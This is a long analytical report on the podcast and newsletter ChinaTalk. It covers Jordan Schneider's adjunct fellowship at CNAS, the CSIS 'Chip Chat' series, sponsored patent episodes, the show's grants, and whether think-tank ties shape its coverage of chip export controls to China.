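# ChinaTalk's ties to the Center for a New American Security and other Washington think tanks

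## What is ChinaTalk, and what is Schneider's position at CNAS?

ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast about China, technology and American policy. Jordan Schneider started it in 2017 from a dormitory at Peking University, where he was a graduate student, and he still edits it. Its guests include staff of think tanks, which research public policy and try to get government to use their findings. Schneider has also held a title at one of them, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, since at least 2021. These ties are relevant because ChinaTalk covers issues on which think tanks hope to influence policy, mainly export controls, which are US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and competition between the two countries in artificial intelligence (AI).

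CNAS specialises in national security and defence. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007. According to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has 45 to 50 full-time employees and ran on $13.6 million in the 2023 financial year. It describes itself as bipartisan, and its leaders and former staff have gone on to work at the Pentagon, the State Department, the White House and the CIA. Campbell was the Biden administration's "Asia czar" by the spring of 2021 (Bade, 2021, *Is Washington prepared for a geopolitical 'tech race'?*).

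The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a large Washington think tank that covers most of foreign policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 and works on AI, chips and other technologies with security uses. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is an older Washington foreign policy institute. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is both a membership organisation and a think tank. Its *Experts* page lists more than eighty full-time, adjunct and visiting scholars.

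People often move between these institutions. Ryan Fedasiuk had the same title as Schneider in the same CNAS programme, and CNAS's *Ryan Fedasiuk* biography also lists jobs at CSET, CSIS and CFR, and a period on leave to advise the State Department on Chinese technology. Shared affiliations are ordinary in a field this small, and on their own they are poor evidence that one institution steers another.

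### Schneider's career before full-time ChinaTalk

Schneider has a history degree from Yale and a master's in economics from Peking University's Yenching Academy. He worked for the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, the hedge fund Bridgewater, and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company also known as Kwai. DigiChina's *Jordan Schneider*, an old biography, says he was based in Beijing and had a newsletter that translated popular technology articles from the Chinese app WeChat each week. ChinaTalk used to be called ChinaEconTalk, and it already had contacts in Washington under that name. The podcast platform Megaphone lists an episode live from Carnegie with Martijn Rasser, then a senior fellow in CNAS's technology programme.

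In March 2021 Schneider took a full-time job at Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies the Chinese economy. He announced it in *Rhodium's Dan Rosen on Hiring Me, 30 Years of China-Watching, Decoupling, Debt*, a ChinaTalk interview with the firm's founding partner. He had been working on ChinaTalk full time for nearly a year and a half, but it did not pay enough to live on. Rosen had noticed that half the Rhodium team seemed to have been on the show. The two agreed that Schneider would continue ChinaTalk on "nights and weekends". Schneider told readers that he still owned it and that it would be "editorially independent from Rhodium". He also expected to feature more Rhodium analysts, because he thought they were good and not because Rosen was making him.

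That interview helps clarify a 2023 funding proposal, in which ChinaTalk said that Schneider had held "a full-time job at a think tank" before that year. This almost certainly refers to Rhodium, though a reader who knows of his CNAS title could easily take it to mean CNAS. Rosen had said of Rhodium in 2021, "We're not a think tank. We're a for-profit entity." But he also called it "kind of a hybrid", and it does public policy research alongside its work for clients, so the loose label is understandable. The proposal also loosely describes ChinaTalk as a part-time project until 2023, omitting the year and a half that Schneider described to Rosen. Nothing found so far suggests that Schneider ever worked for CNAS full time.

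### What an adjunct fellow is

An adjunct fellow is an outside affiliate who holds a title at a think tank but has a main job elsewhere. CNAS (2024) announced three adjuncts for its Technology and National Security Program: Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute; Sam Howell, an analyst for the Afghanistan War Commission; and Tim Fist, who was giving up a full-time CNAS fellowship for the lighter role. The program's director, Vivek Chilukuri, said they would "contribute greatly to our program's ongoing research". In May 2026, CNAS (2026) welcomed Sara Schuman, a managing director at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, as an adjunct senior fellow. Adjuncts presumably gain a respected affiliation to cite in articles and television appearances.

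CNAS does not appear to have published rules on whether it pays adjuncts, who supervises them, how much they must produce or which outside interests they must declare. Its FAQ does not mention adjuncts. CNAS lets its "personnel" take part in political campaigns only as individuals, but it is unclear whether that word includes adjuncts.

Other think tanks publish more about their rules on outside activities. Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) requires nonresident affiliates, its rough equivalent of adjuncts, to file a form on their outside activities every year. The rules are stricter for employees and resident affiliates, who must file their first form within ten days of starting and update it within thirty days of any new activity. A similar policy from CNAS would show whether Schneider has to report ChinaTalk's income and sponsors to anyone there.

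CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy and attributes the views in its publications to their authors alone. It claims editorial control over its own projects and publications. ChinaTalk is not among these, so the published rules give CNAS no say over its episodes or newsletters. Informal influence is harder to rule out, because a think tank with no official positions still chooses its affiliates, and an affiliate may not want to offend the people who gave him a useful title.

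### The record of the fellowship

No announcement of Schneider's appointment has turned up. The earliest dated evidence of it is from 8 February 2021, when CNAS (2021) posted a ChinaTalk interview with its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, by "CNAS adjunct Jordan Schneider". Schneider told listeners about the tie in his notes to the episode, where he suggested that CNAS might be "the hottest think tank in the Asia policy game" and added in brackets, "full disclosure: I'm a CNAS adjunct". The fellowship therefore began at least six weeks before he announced the Rhodium job, and his main occupation at the time was ChinaTalk.

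Most of the other items CNAS has filed under Schneider's name are media work, much of it for outlets with no connection to CNAS. CNAS's *NSA's Pre-History is a Love Story* (2021), a link to his appearance on The Cyberlaw Podcast, came two weeks after the Fontaine interview. CNAS's *The Xi Jinping—Josh Hawley tech consensus* (2021), for another appearance on the same show, followed a month later. The TechCrunch article by Bade came in May.

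The more recent entries are similar. Schneider's current CNAS biography, *Jordan Schneider*, lists him as an Adjunct Fellow in the Technology and National Security Program and shows five recent items: an article calling President Trump's crackdown on foreign students "a gift to China", a ChinaTalk episode on data centres, a television interview about chip exports, and two pieces on AI, one of them about the Chinese company DeepSeek. CNAS sorts the rest into commentaries, podcasts, videos and press coverage, with no heading for research reports. This is only weak evidence that he has written none for CNAS, because the page has a general link for reports.

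Schneider's television interview was on CNBC on 3 March 2025. In its post about the interview, *Expect Trump Administration to Come Down Hard on Chip Exports* (2025), CNAS calls him "Chinatalk's Jordan Schneider" in the headline and introduces him as a CNAS adjunct fellow in the text below.

The data-centre episode, "Building Compute in America", is the item that most looks like a joint production. CNAS lists it under the names of Fist and Schneider. In CNAS's *ChinaTalk* (2025), the entry for 17 March, the only guest is Fist, with the title of senior adjunct fellow at CNAS. The show notes to ChinaTalk's *Building Compute in America* have three guests:

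- Ben Della Rocca, who helped write the executive order on AI infrastructure and had been a director on President Biden's National Security Council.
- Arnab Datta, a director at the Institute for Progress, a newer Washington think tank, and managing director at Employ America.
- Fist, whom ChinaTalk introduced as a director at the Institute for Progress, with no mention of CNAS.

Both descriptions of Fist were accurate, since he had been a CNAS adjunct for a year and his main job was elsewhere. But a series of articles that Fist and Datta had just published on building AI data centres in America prompted the episode. As far as the record shows, CNAS had no part in making it and only listed the recording because two of its adjuncts were talking to each other. The link on CNAS's list goes to the national security site Lawfare, which carries ChinaTalk and "exercises no editorial control over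 this podcast".

I would not read much more into the CNAS listings than that: they show which appearances CNAS wanted to associate with its name.

It is unclear whether Schneider is still at CNAS. CNAS listed him as an adjunct fellow on 17 June 2026, and no later source has been found that confirms the post or reports its end. An older version of ChinaTalk's About page, *What is ChinaTalk?*, includes his statement "I'm also a fellow at American think tank CNAS", but by November 2026 his biography there no longer mentioned CNAS. The introduction to *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, also omits the fellowship and describes him as ChinaTalk's founder and editor-in-chief. The fellowship may have lapsed, but these omissions don't prove it, since people also shorten their biographies and the founder of a well-known outlet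 has less need to cite an outside affiliation.

Schneider has two other affiliations on record. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia, lists him as a non-resident senior fellow in its Asia Program. Its biography is weak evidence that the fellowship is active, because it still lists Rhodium as his current employer and so looks several years out of date. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Jordan Schneider* biography, which was online in December 2025, describes him as an advisor to the organisation and "a fellow at CNAS". Like the old About page, it omits the word "adjunct", which makes his tie to CNAS sound closer than it is.

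### From "media outfit" to "hybrid think tank"

Schneider's description of ChinaTalk has changed a lot in three years. In his 2023 proposal on the funding site Manifund, he wrote, "We're a media outfit, not a think-tank or university." He argued that think tanks produce polished quarterly reports and "definitive" documents that they hope will last for years. He accepted that this suits fields where policy ought to be stable, such as trade, but thought it far too slow for AI. He also claimed that ChinaTalk's work was much more engaging than anything from academia or think tanks, and gave this as one reason for not doing a PhD.

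Although ChinaTalk was described as "not a think-tank," much of the plan resembled think-tank work. Schneider wanted to hire a full-time fellow to research AI safety in China, and he said he had briefed senior US officials himself. Because ChinaTalk was legally a sole proprietorship, he planned to take any philanthropic money in partnership with the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank that would handle the grants.

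Around the start of 2025 he dropped the distinction. ChinaTalk announced in a post on its plans that it was growing a "ChinaTalk Institute" into "a full-fledged think tank". It modeled the institute on the Institute for Progress, where Fist and Datta work, and intended it to be non-partisan, "internet-native" and readable. ChinaTalk had by then hired its first two full-time employees. By November 2026 its About page described ChinaTalk as a "hybrid think tank and media outlet".

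Schneider explained the choice behind that label most clearly in ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*, from the end of 2025. He wrote that he had spent the year testing whether to build a research team or to keep writing and recording when he felt like it, which he called "an extended Ezra Klein cosplay", after the New York Times podcaster. He chose the team, named four analysts he had brought on, and described their work as the "self-driven think tank position I wish existed" when he was in his twenties.

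In the same review, Schneider gives his fullest criticism of traditional think tanks, mostly about their incentives. Funders expect "long reports and small in-person events", so think tanks budget for those. Podcasts, newsletters and quick responses to the news often have no funding of their own, and fellows produce them in their spare time. As a result, think tanks don't hire people who are good at this work or train people to do it. Schneider argued that a long report on US-China technology may no longer matter by the time it comes out. ChinaTalk responds to these incentives by taking only unrestricted funding, which is not tied to a particular project, and he admitted that this has kept the staff small.

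This account of incentives is plausible, and Schneider has seen think tanks up close. But he gave no figures on how they pay for short work, and by his own count CSIS has 40 podcasts, which suggests that podcasts are not an afterthought there. He also has a stake in the argument. He was seeking money in the 2023 proposal, and in the 2025 review he asks potential funders to get in touch. He compares ChinaTalk's audience with those of CFR, Brookings, the Atlantic Council and CSIS, but not CNAS, and he treats its newsletter as the largest think tank publication on Substack. He is competing with the institutions in his comparison for readers, young analysts and donors, while he has himself been listed on the staff pages of two think tanks.

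In April 2026 Schneider devoted an episode to the subject, with Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress and Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right. ChinaTalk billed it as a discussion of what newer Washington think tanks do differently and "why the old model is broken". One topic was "counterfactual policy impact", meaning the difference work makes compared with what would have happened without it, as a better goal than publishing white papers. Another was the problems with project-based funding, which is close to Schneider's own complaint. The show notes also include a case for having the person who wrote a policy brief promote it in Congress, instead of handing it to a communications department.

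One guest's organisation, the Institute for Progress, tries to work across party lines, while the other's, the Foundation for American Innovation, builds a broad coalition among conservatives. Both belong to the newer group of think tanks, and the episode had no guest from an older institution to defend the long report.

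## Which think tanks work with ChinaTalk, and who pays?

People from the older institutions do appear on ChinaTalk, some of them often. The show's ties to think tanks take four forms: single appearances, repeat appearances by the same person, jointly made series, and funding from the think tank. An interview is weak evidence of a relationship, since it may take only an email and a free hour. A joint series or a grant involves an agreement between two organisations, and CSIS has both made a series with ChinaTalk and given it a grant.

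### Guests

Many of the documented appearances are one-offs. ChinaTalk's *Sitemap* (2025), an index of that year's posts, lists Mike Froman, the president of CFR and a former US Trade Representative, on running a think tank. It also lists Helen Toner on taking over at CSET, and Jeff Alstott of RAND, a large policy research organisation, on how facts can shape technology policy. The index often lists the podcast and newsletter versions of an interview separately, so a name that appears twice may refer to one conversation. ChinaTalk's 2023 funding proposal cites an older piece, from after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with Carnegie's nuclear expert Tong Zhao on China's growing arsenal.

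ChinaTalk has few known guests from CNAS, where Schneider himself held a title. Martijn Rasser appeared when the show was called ChinaEconTalk, Richard Fontaine in February 2021, and Tim Fist in March 2025. There may well be others, because most episode titles don't give the guest's employer.

The most frequent guest in the recent titles is Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*. He appeared at the start of 2025 with Lennart Heim of RAND, and both returned in August to discuss the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Schneider (2025) also posted that episode, *EMERGENCY POD*, on Lawfare. Miller returned in the autumn for an emergency episode on China's rare earth controls, and again in early 2026. He is a professor at Tufts University, but according to the German Marshall Fund's *Chip Wars Revisited*, he also holds a non-resident post at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

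Jon Czin of Brookings appeared on ChinaTalk in autumn 2025 to discuss purges in the Chinese military, and its *Sitemap* (2026) lists him again a few months later. Chris McGuire, now at CFR, appeared twice that autumn, once with Miller on rare earths and once on whether Huawei could catch up with Nvidia.

ChinaTalk introduced both men mainly by their government work. It called Czin a "longtime CIA China analyst now in the think tank world" and didn't name Brookings. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* describes McGuire's decade as a civil servant at the State Department, including a senior technology post on President Biden's National Security Council. This suggests that many of the think tank guests were invited for their government experience. Officials who leave government often go to think tanks, so a host who wants people with recent experience of China policy will end up interviewing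 think tank staff, whatever he thinks of their employers.

In 2022 ChinaTalk named CSET its "Think Tank of the Year". The award shows that Schneider admired CSET's work, which is a reason to invite its staff, but it isn't evidence that CSET had any say over the show.

### Counting the host's favourites

One way to get past individual examples is to count. At the end of 2025 ChinaTalk published a list of its most memorable podcast episodes of the year. The heading says ten, but there are twelve entries, with fifteen main guests between them. (This leaves out people whom an entry mentions only for a different episode, such as Ezra Klein.)

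The list gives few employers, so the table puts each guest in one group based on their main publicly known job in 2025. Jake Sullivan had a Harvard post by then, but he counts as a former official because Schneider interviewed him about being national security adviser.

| Main job in 2025 | Guests | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Think tank | Jon Czin (Brookings), Rush Doshi (CFR), Chris McGuire (CFR), Dan Wang (Hoover Institution) | 4 |
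| University | Chris Miller, Michael Horowitz, Sergey Radchenko, Joseph Torigian, Benjamin Nathans | 5 |
| Former official | Jake Sullivan | 1 |
| Journalist | Shashank Joshi, Ian Johnson | 2 |
| Other | Kevin Xu (investor), Tanner Greer (essayist), Ian Toll (popular historian) | 3 |

None of the fifteen had a main job at CNAS, and ChinaTalk describes none of them as a CNAS affiliate.

The other rows depend largely on how one classifies people with two affiliations. Counting every current post adds Miller (American Enterprise Institute) and Horowitz (CFR) to the think tank group, which rises from four to at least six. Counting every past government job raises the number of former officials from one to at least five, since Czin, McGuire, Doshi and Horowitz had all worked on security policy for the government. Adjunct titles, like Fist's at CNAS, are the easiest to miss because people seldom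 list them first.

The zero for CNAS is also weak evidence about the other shows that year. Schneider chose these episodes from about a hundred because he remembered them fondly. He wrote that he felt he had been preparing for the Sullivan interview for five years. A third of the entries are about history, where the usual guest is an academic with a new book. A solid discussion of chip policy with a think tank analyst is less likely to become a favourite. The list includes neither the Fist episode nor any episode of the CSIS series. Even a random sample of twelve shows would be too small to settle much. If a think tank had supplied ten of the hundred shows, the sample would miss all ten about a quarter of the time.

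### The CSIS "Chip Chat" series

The closest collaboration on record is "CSIS Chip Chat", three episodes that ChinaTalk made with CSIS in the first half of 2025.

Andrei Iancu, who ran the US Patent and Trademark Office in President Trump's first term, was the guest on the first, ChinaTalk's *Innovation Emergency with Trump 1.0's Patent Director*. He argued that America is losing its lead in technology because its patents are weak. He said Congress has not rewritten the rule on what can be patented since 1793, so nobody is sure how it applies to AI. A Supreme Court ruling in a case involving eBay also made it hard for patent owners who win in court to stop infringers from using their inventions. The owners often get only money, which Iancu compared to being unable to evict a stranger who moves into your back bedroom and pays rent. Chinese companies were getting three times as many patents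 as American ones, and six times as many in deep machine learning. He backed several bills in Congress to strengthen patent owners' rights.

Schneider pushed back, asking whether the Chinese numbers might just reflect incentives to file patents, and whether the market values of Baidu and Meta would be a better guide. Iancu replied that he knew of no reliable study showing that Chinese patents were weaker, and that other indicators, such as journal articles and science graduates, pointed the same way. But nobody on the episode argued for weaker patent protection, a position Iancu attributed to much of big tech.

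The disclosure reads "Thanks to CSIS for partnering with us to bring you this episode". The introduction mentions Iancu's government job and his law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, but not any post at CSIS. CSIS's *Andrei Iancu* biography lists him as senior adviser to its Renewing American Innovation programme. A CSIS fellow introduced him as one of the programme's cofounders at a CSIS event a few years earlier, *The China Innovation Challenge*. Iancu's guest that day, the law professor Jonathan Barnett, made a similar argument about the eBay ruling, the loss of the right to exclude infringers and competition with China.

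So ChinaTalk's audience knew that CSIS was involved, but could easily have taken Iancu for an outside expert. He was making an argument that a CSIS programme he had helped found was already promoting. CSIS's biography of him is undated, so there is a small chance that he had no current title there when the episode came out, but his role in founding the programme would still have been worth mentioning.

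ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy*, recorded on 18 April 2025, introduces "CSIS' Bill Reinsch", who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Clinton. The other guest was Jay Goldberg, who writes a blog on the chip business. Reinsch listed four goals that Trump seemed to have for tariffs: revenge on trading partners, bargaining, revenue, and bringing factories home. He said these conflict, because a tariff that Trump bargains away raises no money. He also said that US export controls had sped up China's plan to make its own chips but not changed it. Goldberg thought the tariffs would help Chinese makers of older and analogue chips, because China's counter-tariffs made chips from American rivals such as Texas Instruments more expensive in China. ChinaTalk calls the episode a "CSIS-ChinaTalk Chip Chat" in its podcast notes but doesn't say there whether CSIS paid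 for it.

The last guest was Bruce Andrews, a former Deputy Secretary of Commerce who had until recently led government affairs at Intel. ChinaTalk's *Chips Act Lore + a Department of Competitiveness*, recorded on 6 May, lists both jobs and calls him a fellow at CSIS. Andrews told the story of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States, and acknowledged that Intel would be its biggest beneficiary. He also proposed turning the Commerce Department into a "Department of Competitiveness" with more power over industrial policy. Schneider liked the idea and told him it should be his "first CSIS piece". CSIS's *Resident Experts and Staff* page lists Andrews in the same programme as Iancu.

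CSIS clearly supplied much of the talent, but the episodes didn't present a unified message. Iancu was "very encouraged" by Trump's early appointments, while Reinsch thought China had outplayed Trump in the trade talks of his first term. All three assumed that America must compete with China in chips, as most guests on a show about US-China technology would. It isn't publicly known whether CSIS chose the topics, saw the episodes before release or paid for them.

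### A trade group as sponsor

An episode from the previous summer makes the omission of Iancu's CSIS role look less like a one-off. Schneider and Ottinger (2024) interviewed Brian Pomper in *History and Future of Global Patent Policy*, which was sponsored by the Innovation Alliance, a coalition of technology companies that favour strong patents. ChinaTalk thanked the Alliance by name and explained what it stands for. It introduced Pomper as a former Senate trade lawyer and a partner at the law firm Akin Gump.

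Pomper also runs the Innovation Alliance. IPWatchdog's *Brian Pomper* biography says he has been its executive director since 2009, and Knowledge Ecology International's *Public Comments by Brian Pomper* gives him the same title. Neither page is dated, but the biography describes continuous service, so he almost certainly held the job in August 2024. The Alliance, too, left out his role when it posted the introduction on its website.

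A lobby group sponsored an interview with its own director, and the introduction disclosed the sponsor but not the connection. Pomper did call himself a "trade lobbyist" early in the conversation, so attentive listeners would have known he was an advocate. Schneider also challenged him by citing Elon Musk, who has said that SpaceX patents almost nothing. Still, one more sentence in the introduction would have told listeners that Pomper worked for the sponsor.

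In January 2025 the Alliance sponsored another episode, *Patents and National Power*, in which Schneider and Ottinger (2025) interviewed Adam Mossoff, a law professor at George Mason University. He has no known post at the Alliance, though Pomper had called him a friend on the earlier show. ChinaTalk again credited the sponsor, and Schneider asked Mossoff to give the best case for the other side, which he did briefly. Mossoff also praised Iancu's record at the patent office. Iancu appeared on ChinaTalk within weeks, through CSIS.

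That makes three episodes in well under a year that argued for stronger patents, two with money from a trade group and one in partnership with a think tank. Judging by their titles, no 2025 episode was built around a critic of strong patents. This is the clearest case in the record of outside partners affecting what ChinaTalk covered, and the trade group had a larger part in it than any think tank. Still, Schneider may simply find the subject interesting, and others also see patents as part of the competition with China.

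### Grants and donations

In his mid-2023 Manifund proposal, Schneider put ChinaTalk's budget at $35,000 a year over the previous two years. It had no outside funding, and its income came from subscriptions and occasional advertisements. He asked for $150,000 for a core project on China and AI, including $85,000 for a full-time fellow. The donations listed with the proposal total $37,567, about a quarter of what he requested, and the largest was $20,000. It is unclear whether any of this money went through the Foreign Policy Research Institute, as he had planned.

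The comments under the proposal help explain why funding had been so scarce. Joel Becker, who had money to give away on Manifund and offered $15,000 in all, wrote after a call with Schneider that philanthropists were "scared to touch China", partly because they lacked expertise and partly for political reasons. People in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, also worried about encouraging an AI race. Becker reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, was very enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider grants that small. This second-hand account suggests that a major funder liked ChinaTalk about three years before its grant.

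More supporters had appeared by early 2025, when ChinaTalk thanked four by name:

- Emergent Ventures, a grant programme at the Mercatus Center, which is itself a think tank at George Mason University.
- Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.
- Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

By November 2026, ChinaTalk's About page listed mostly different supporters. The past grantors were CSIS, Anthropic, Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), the US-Japan Foundation, the Andrew Marshall Foundation, Macroscopic Ventures and Emergent Ventures. The corporate sponsors were Cognition, Accenture Federal Services, Cape, ElevenLabs and the Innovation Alliance. Only Emergent Ventures appears as a supporter on both lists, so the newer one is probably incomplete.

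ChinaTalk doesn't publish the amounts or dates of these grants. Coefficient Giving's grant is from 2026, but no figure for it has turned up. The missing dates matter most for Anthropic, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a guest in early 2025 and nothing public shows whether the grant came before or after his appearance. Without the amounts, it is impossible to tell how much ChinaTalk depends on any one donor. CSIS, for example, might have given a few thousand dollars or a large share of a year's budget.

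Some of this money also goes to think tanks whose staff appear on the show. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided most of the money to launch CSET in 2019 and has paid for work on AI at CNAS. This report has not established whether CSIS and Carnegie share a funder with ChinaTalk. A shared funder is weak evidence of coordination here, because Coefficient Giving supports so much of the AI policy field that any two organisations in it have a fair chance of sharing it as a donor. It may still help explain why the same topics and people keep coming up, since funders pick organisations that already work on what they care about.

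### Is the funding really unrestricted?

Schneider's claim at the end of 2025 that ChinaTalk was "only accepting unrestricted funding" seems at first to conflict with these arrangements. That year it made three episodes with CSIS and one for the Innovation Alliance. On its About page, ChinaTalk now offers advertisers "sponsored content and paid interviews", but doesn't say who would pay whom or how it would label the result. In 2023, when Manifund's Austin Chen suggested buying advertising as well as making a grant, Schneider was open to the idea and proposed a sponsored series on topics that matter to effective altruists. There is no sign that the series happened.

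The claim makes sense if "funding" means donations and not sales. Schneider complained about grants that tie analysts to long reports, and a company that sponsors one podcast episode doesn't do that. On this reading, the Innovation Alliance was a customer, and so is anyone who buys a paid interview. Readers may care less about the difference than he does, since a sponsor can still get its subject and its guest onto the show.

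CSIS is hard to reconcile with the claim because ChinaTalk lists it as a grantor rather than a sponsor. If its grant paid for Chip Chat, the money was tied to three episodes on a set theme and would ordinarily count as restricted funding. The claim could still be true if the grant was for something else, or if Schneider adopted the rule against restricted funding only after the series ended in May 2025.

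## Do the ties shape how ChinaTalk presents China and AI?

Partners can affect single episodes, as they did with patents. A broader claim is that regular contact with national security think tanks leads the show to treat AI mainly as a contest between states, with export controls as the central policy question. This claim is largely right about how ChinaTalk covers chips, but much weaker as an explanation of why. People with no known tie to CNAS take the same position on chips as Schneider, and some of the think tank people he talks to are less convinced than he is by the idea of a race.

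Good evidence that the ties shape ChinaTalk's coverage would be ChinaTalk adopting positions after CNAS published them, changing its positions when CNAS did, or leaving out views that similar shows include. Open disagreement with think tank guests would count against it, as would signs that Schneider held his views before he had the CNAS title. Agreement alone is weak evidence, since two people can independently reach the same conclusion from the same facts.

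### Chip sales to China

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall just under the limits that the US set in 2023. It is slow at the calculations used to train AI models, but its fast memory makes it good at running them. The Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025, then allowed it that summer in return for 15% of the revenue.

Schneider discussed the reversal in August with Lennart Heim and Chris Miller, and began by laying out both sides. Selling would strengthen Chinese AI companies and might help China's military and intelligence services. It might also take customers away from Huawei and keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's software. He rejected the argument that access to chips made in Taiwan makes China less likely to invade, because he thought chips would rank about twelfth among a Chinese leader's concerns. One of his main complaints was that Trump had got so little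 for the concession. He would have asked China to stop "messing with the Philippines", or spent the money on drones for Taiwan.

Schneider also asked how much of China's rise America should accept. Miller replied that the aim was not to make China poorer, and that the question was who would lead in AI. He added, "Both sides of this argument agree on that basic framing." This is probably the best evidence for the description. All three took the case for selling seriously, but only as another way for America to stay ahead.

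By December the tone had hardened. Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and Schneider hosted Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, another Washington think tank. This time the speakers raised arguments for selling only to rebut them. Alperovitch called the decision "a disaster" and compared it to selling supercomputers to the Soviet Union. Schneider found it "ludicrous" that Nvidia expected AI to transform every field except the military, and thought its hope of locking China into CUDA "far-fetched".

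CNAS staff reached the same conclusion. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders called strong controls the "surest path" to American leadership in AI. They calculated that the new policy would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, about twice what its own factories were likely to make that year. But they were more measured than Alperovitch, noting that America's lead would still grow if its computing power kept tripling every year and exports to China stayed fixed.

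The dates don't suggest that ChinaTalk was waiting for CNAS. Its H200 episode came out about a month before that analysis. On 3 September 2025, CNAS (2025) posted an article arguing that Chinese labs could probably leave Nvidia's software, since other labs had done so without political pressure. Heim had already made much the same argument on ChinaTalk in August, using Google and OpenAI as examples.

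But publication dates are a crude test, because people in this field talk to each other long before they publish, and Heim has worked with both ChinaTalk and CNAS. CNAS's 21 August roundup, *Sharper* (2025), names him as one of five contributors of commentary and lists a piece titled "America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China", the same proposal he made on ChinaTalk that month. CNAS also thanks him for comments on drafts of Egan's report on computing power. He was at RAND when he appeared on ChinaTalk, so if he carried ideas between CNAS and ChinaTalk, Schneider's fellowship had little to do with it.

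Washington think tanks don't all agree about chip sales either. Castro (2025), in *Letting US Companies Sell Second-Tier Chips to China Is the Right Move*, argued that blocking the H20 would punish American firms for following the rules and give Chinese competitors an opening. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, made a similar case in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), arguing that bans speed up China's chipmakers by removing their competition. At Carnegie, Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Trump could still keep America's edge.

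Contact with think tanks in general therefore can't explain Schneider's position, though contact with a particular group of them might. Some members of that group campaigned openly. Twenty people signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), including Liza Tobin of CNAS, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and even someone from ITIF. Schneider did not sign, although he may not have been asked. Outside the think tanks, the blogger Zvi took the same position as Schneider and quoted him in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*.

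All these writers assume that America should stay ahead of China. ITIF defended chip sales by arguing that bans help China catch up. Schneider could have picked up that assumption almost anywhere in Washington.

### The November 2026 emergency episode

Renting chips became a bigger dispute the following year. Chinese companies that can't import advanced chips can still use them over the internet in data centres abroad. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule against this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires one for sending such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with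 an exception for many American buyers.

ChinaTalk released an emergency episode on 16 November, "BIS Finally Closes Loopholes!?" Both guests had worked on President Biden's National Security Council: Chris McGuire, now at CFR, and Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China and Taiwan who is now at Columbia University. The show notes correctly state that Commerce credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which BIS (2026) described as "written by and at the direction of" those two bodies.

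The topics included whether Chinese firms would rent chips in northern Virginia instead, whether Trump would stand by the rule when he met Xi Jinping, and why violators face so few consequences. These are good questions, but most are about how to make the controls work better, on the assumption that they should work.

The show notes also put the loophole at two-fifths of China's AI computing power, "by ChinaTalk's estimate". The figure appears to come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

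| Source of computing power | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these numbers the remote share is about 36%, so "two-fifths" rounds it up a little. The range matters more, because remote access could supply anything from a quarter to a half of the total even if the other three sources are at their central estimates. The article calls this part "the mother of all uncertainties". Its author ran a simulation that drew repeatedly from a plausible range for each known group of data centres, then applied a multiplier for undiscovered access. The largest unknown among the known groups was a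 ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, worked backwards from what China's AI models need and got almost the same total. This supports the estimate of the total, but gives less support to the estimate of the remote share. The show notes mention none of this uncertainty.

But the article is not uniformly alarmist. It doubts that Chinese companies can use the remote chips for large-scale training, because of long-distance delays. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) disagrees. It considers cloud computing "more than sufficient" for training the most advanced models, and thinks Alibaba and ByteDance have mostly trained theirs this way. If Carnegie is right, ChinaTalk understated the loophole's importance.

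The article also contains the most direct borrowing from CNAS on record. It takes its median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 from CNAS and uses the same method to estimate 2025. But the article credits CNAS, and 140,000 chips are only about 5% of the total. Any analyst of chip smuggling would probably have started from the same paper.

### Who was missing?

The November episode had no guest from a chip company, a cloud provider or a Chinese firm, and none known for favouring closer engagement with China. Two former officials did discuss Nvidia's motives. Two days later, CSIS published *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), which discussed the rule's implications for industry as well as for competition with China.

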